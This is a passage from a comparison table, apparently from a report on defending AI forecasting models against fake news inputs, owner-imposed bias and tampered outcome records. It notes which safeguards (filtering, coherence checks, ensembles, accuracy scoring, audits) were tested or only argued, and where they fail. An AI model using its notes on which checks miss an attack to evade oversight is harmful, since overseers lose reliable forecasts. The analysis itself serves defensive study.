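| Filtering articles | Tested on AI: stops invented stories, misses most edited ones | Only argued: no help, as the owner runs the filter | Only argued: no help |
| Coherence checks | Only argued: miss a lie the model fully believes | Only argued: may expose a careless tilt | Only argued: no help |
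| Combining different models | Tested on AI: the same kind of fake fools each of them | Only argued: exposes a tilt in one model but not a shared one | Only argued: no help |
| Scoring on resolved questions | Tested on AI: average accuracy can hide an attack | Only argued: finds large tilts, slowly | Only argued: rewards whoever altered the record |
| Separating payer from forecaster | Only argued: no help | Tested elsewhere: mixed results for credit ratings | Only argued: no help |
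| Outside audit | Only argued: can trace a fake source afterwards | Tested elsewhere: mixed results for fiscal councils | Only argued: can compare the record with other measurements |
| Penalties | Tested elsewhere: signs of LIBOR manipulation faded | Only argued: need proof of who ordered the tilt | Only argued: need an identifiable culprit |
| Averages over time and limits on what a forecast triggers | Only argued: reduce the reward for a brief distortion | Only argued: reduce the reward, but a lasting tilt survives | Tested elsewhere: a 60-second average curbed late pushes on Bitcoin |
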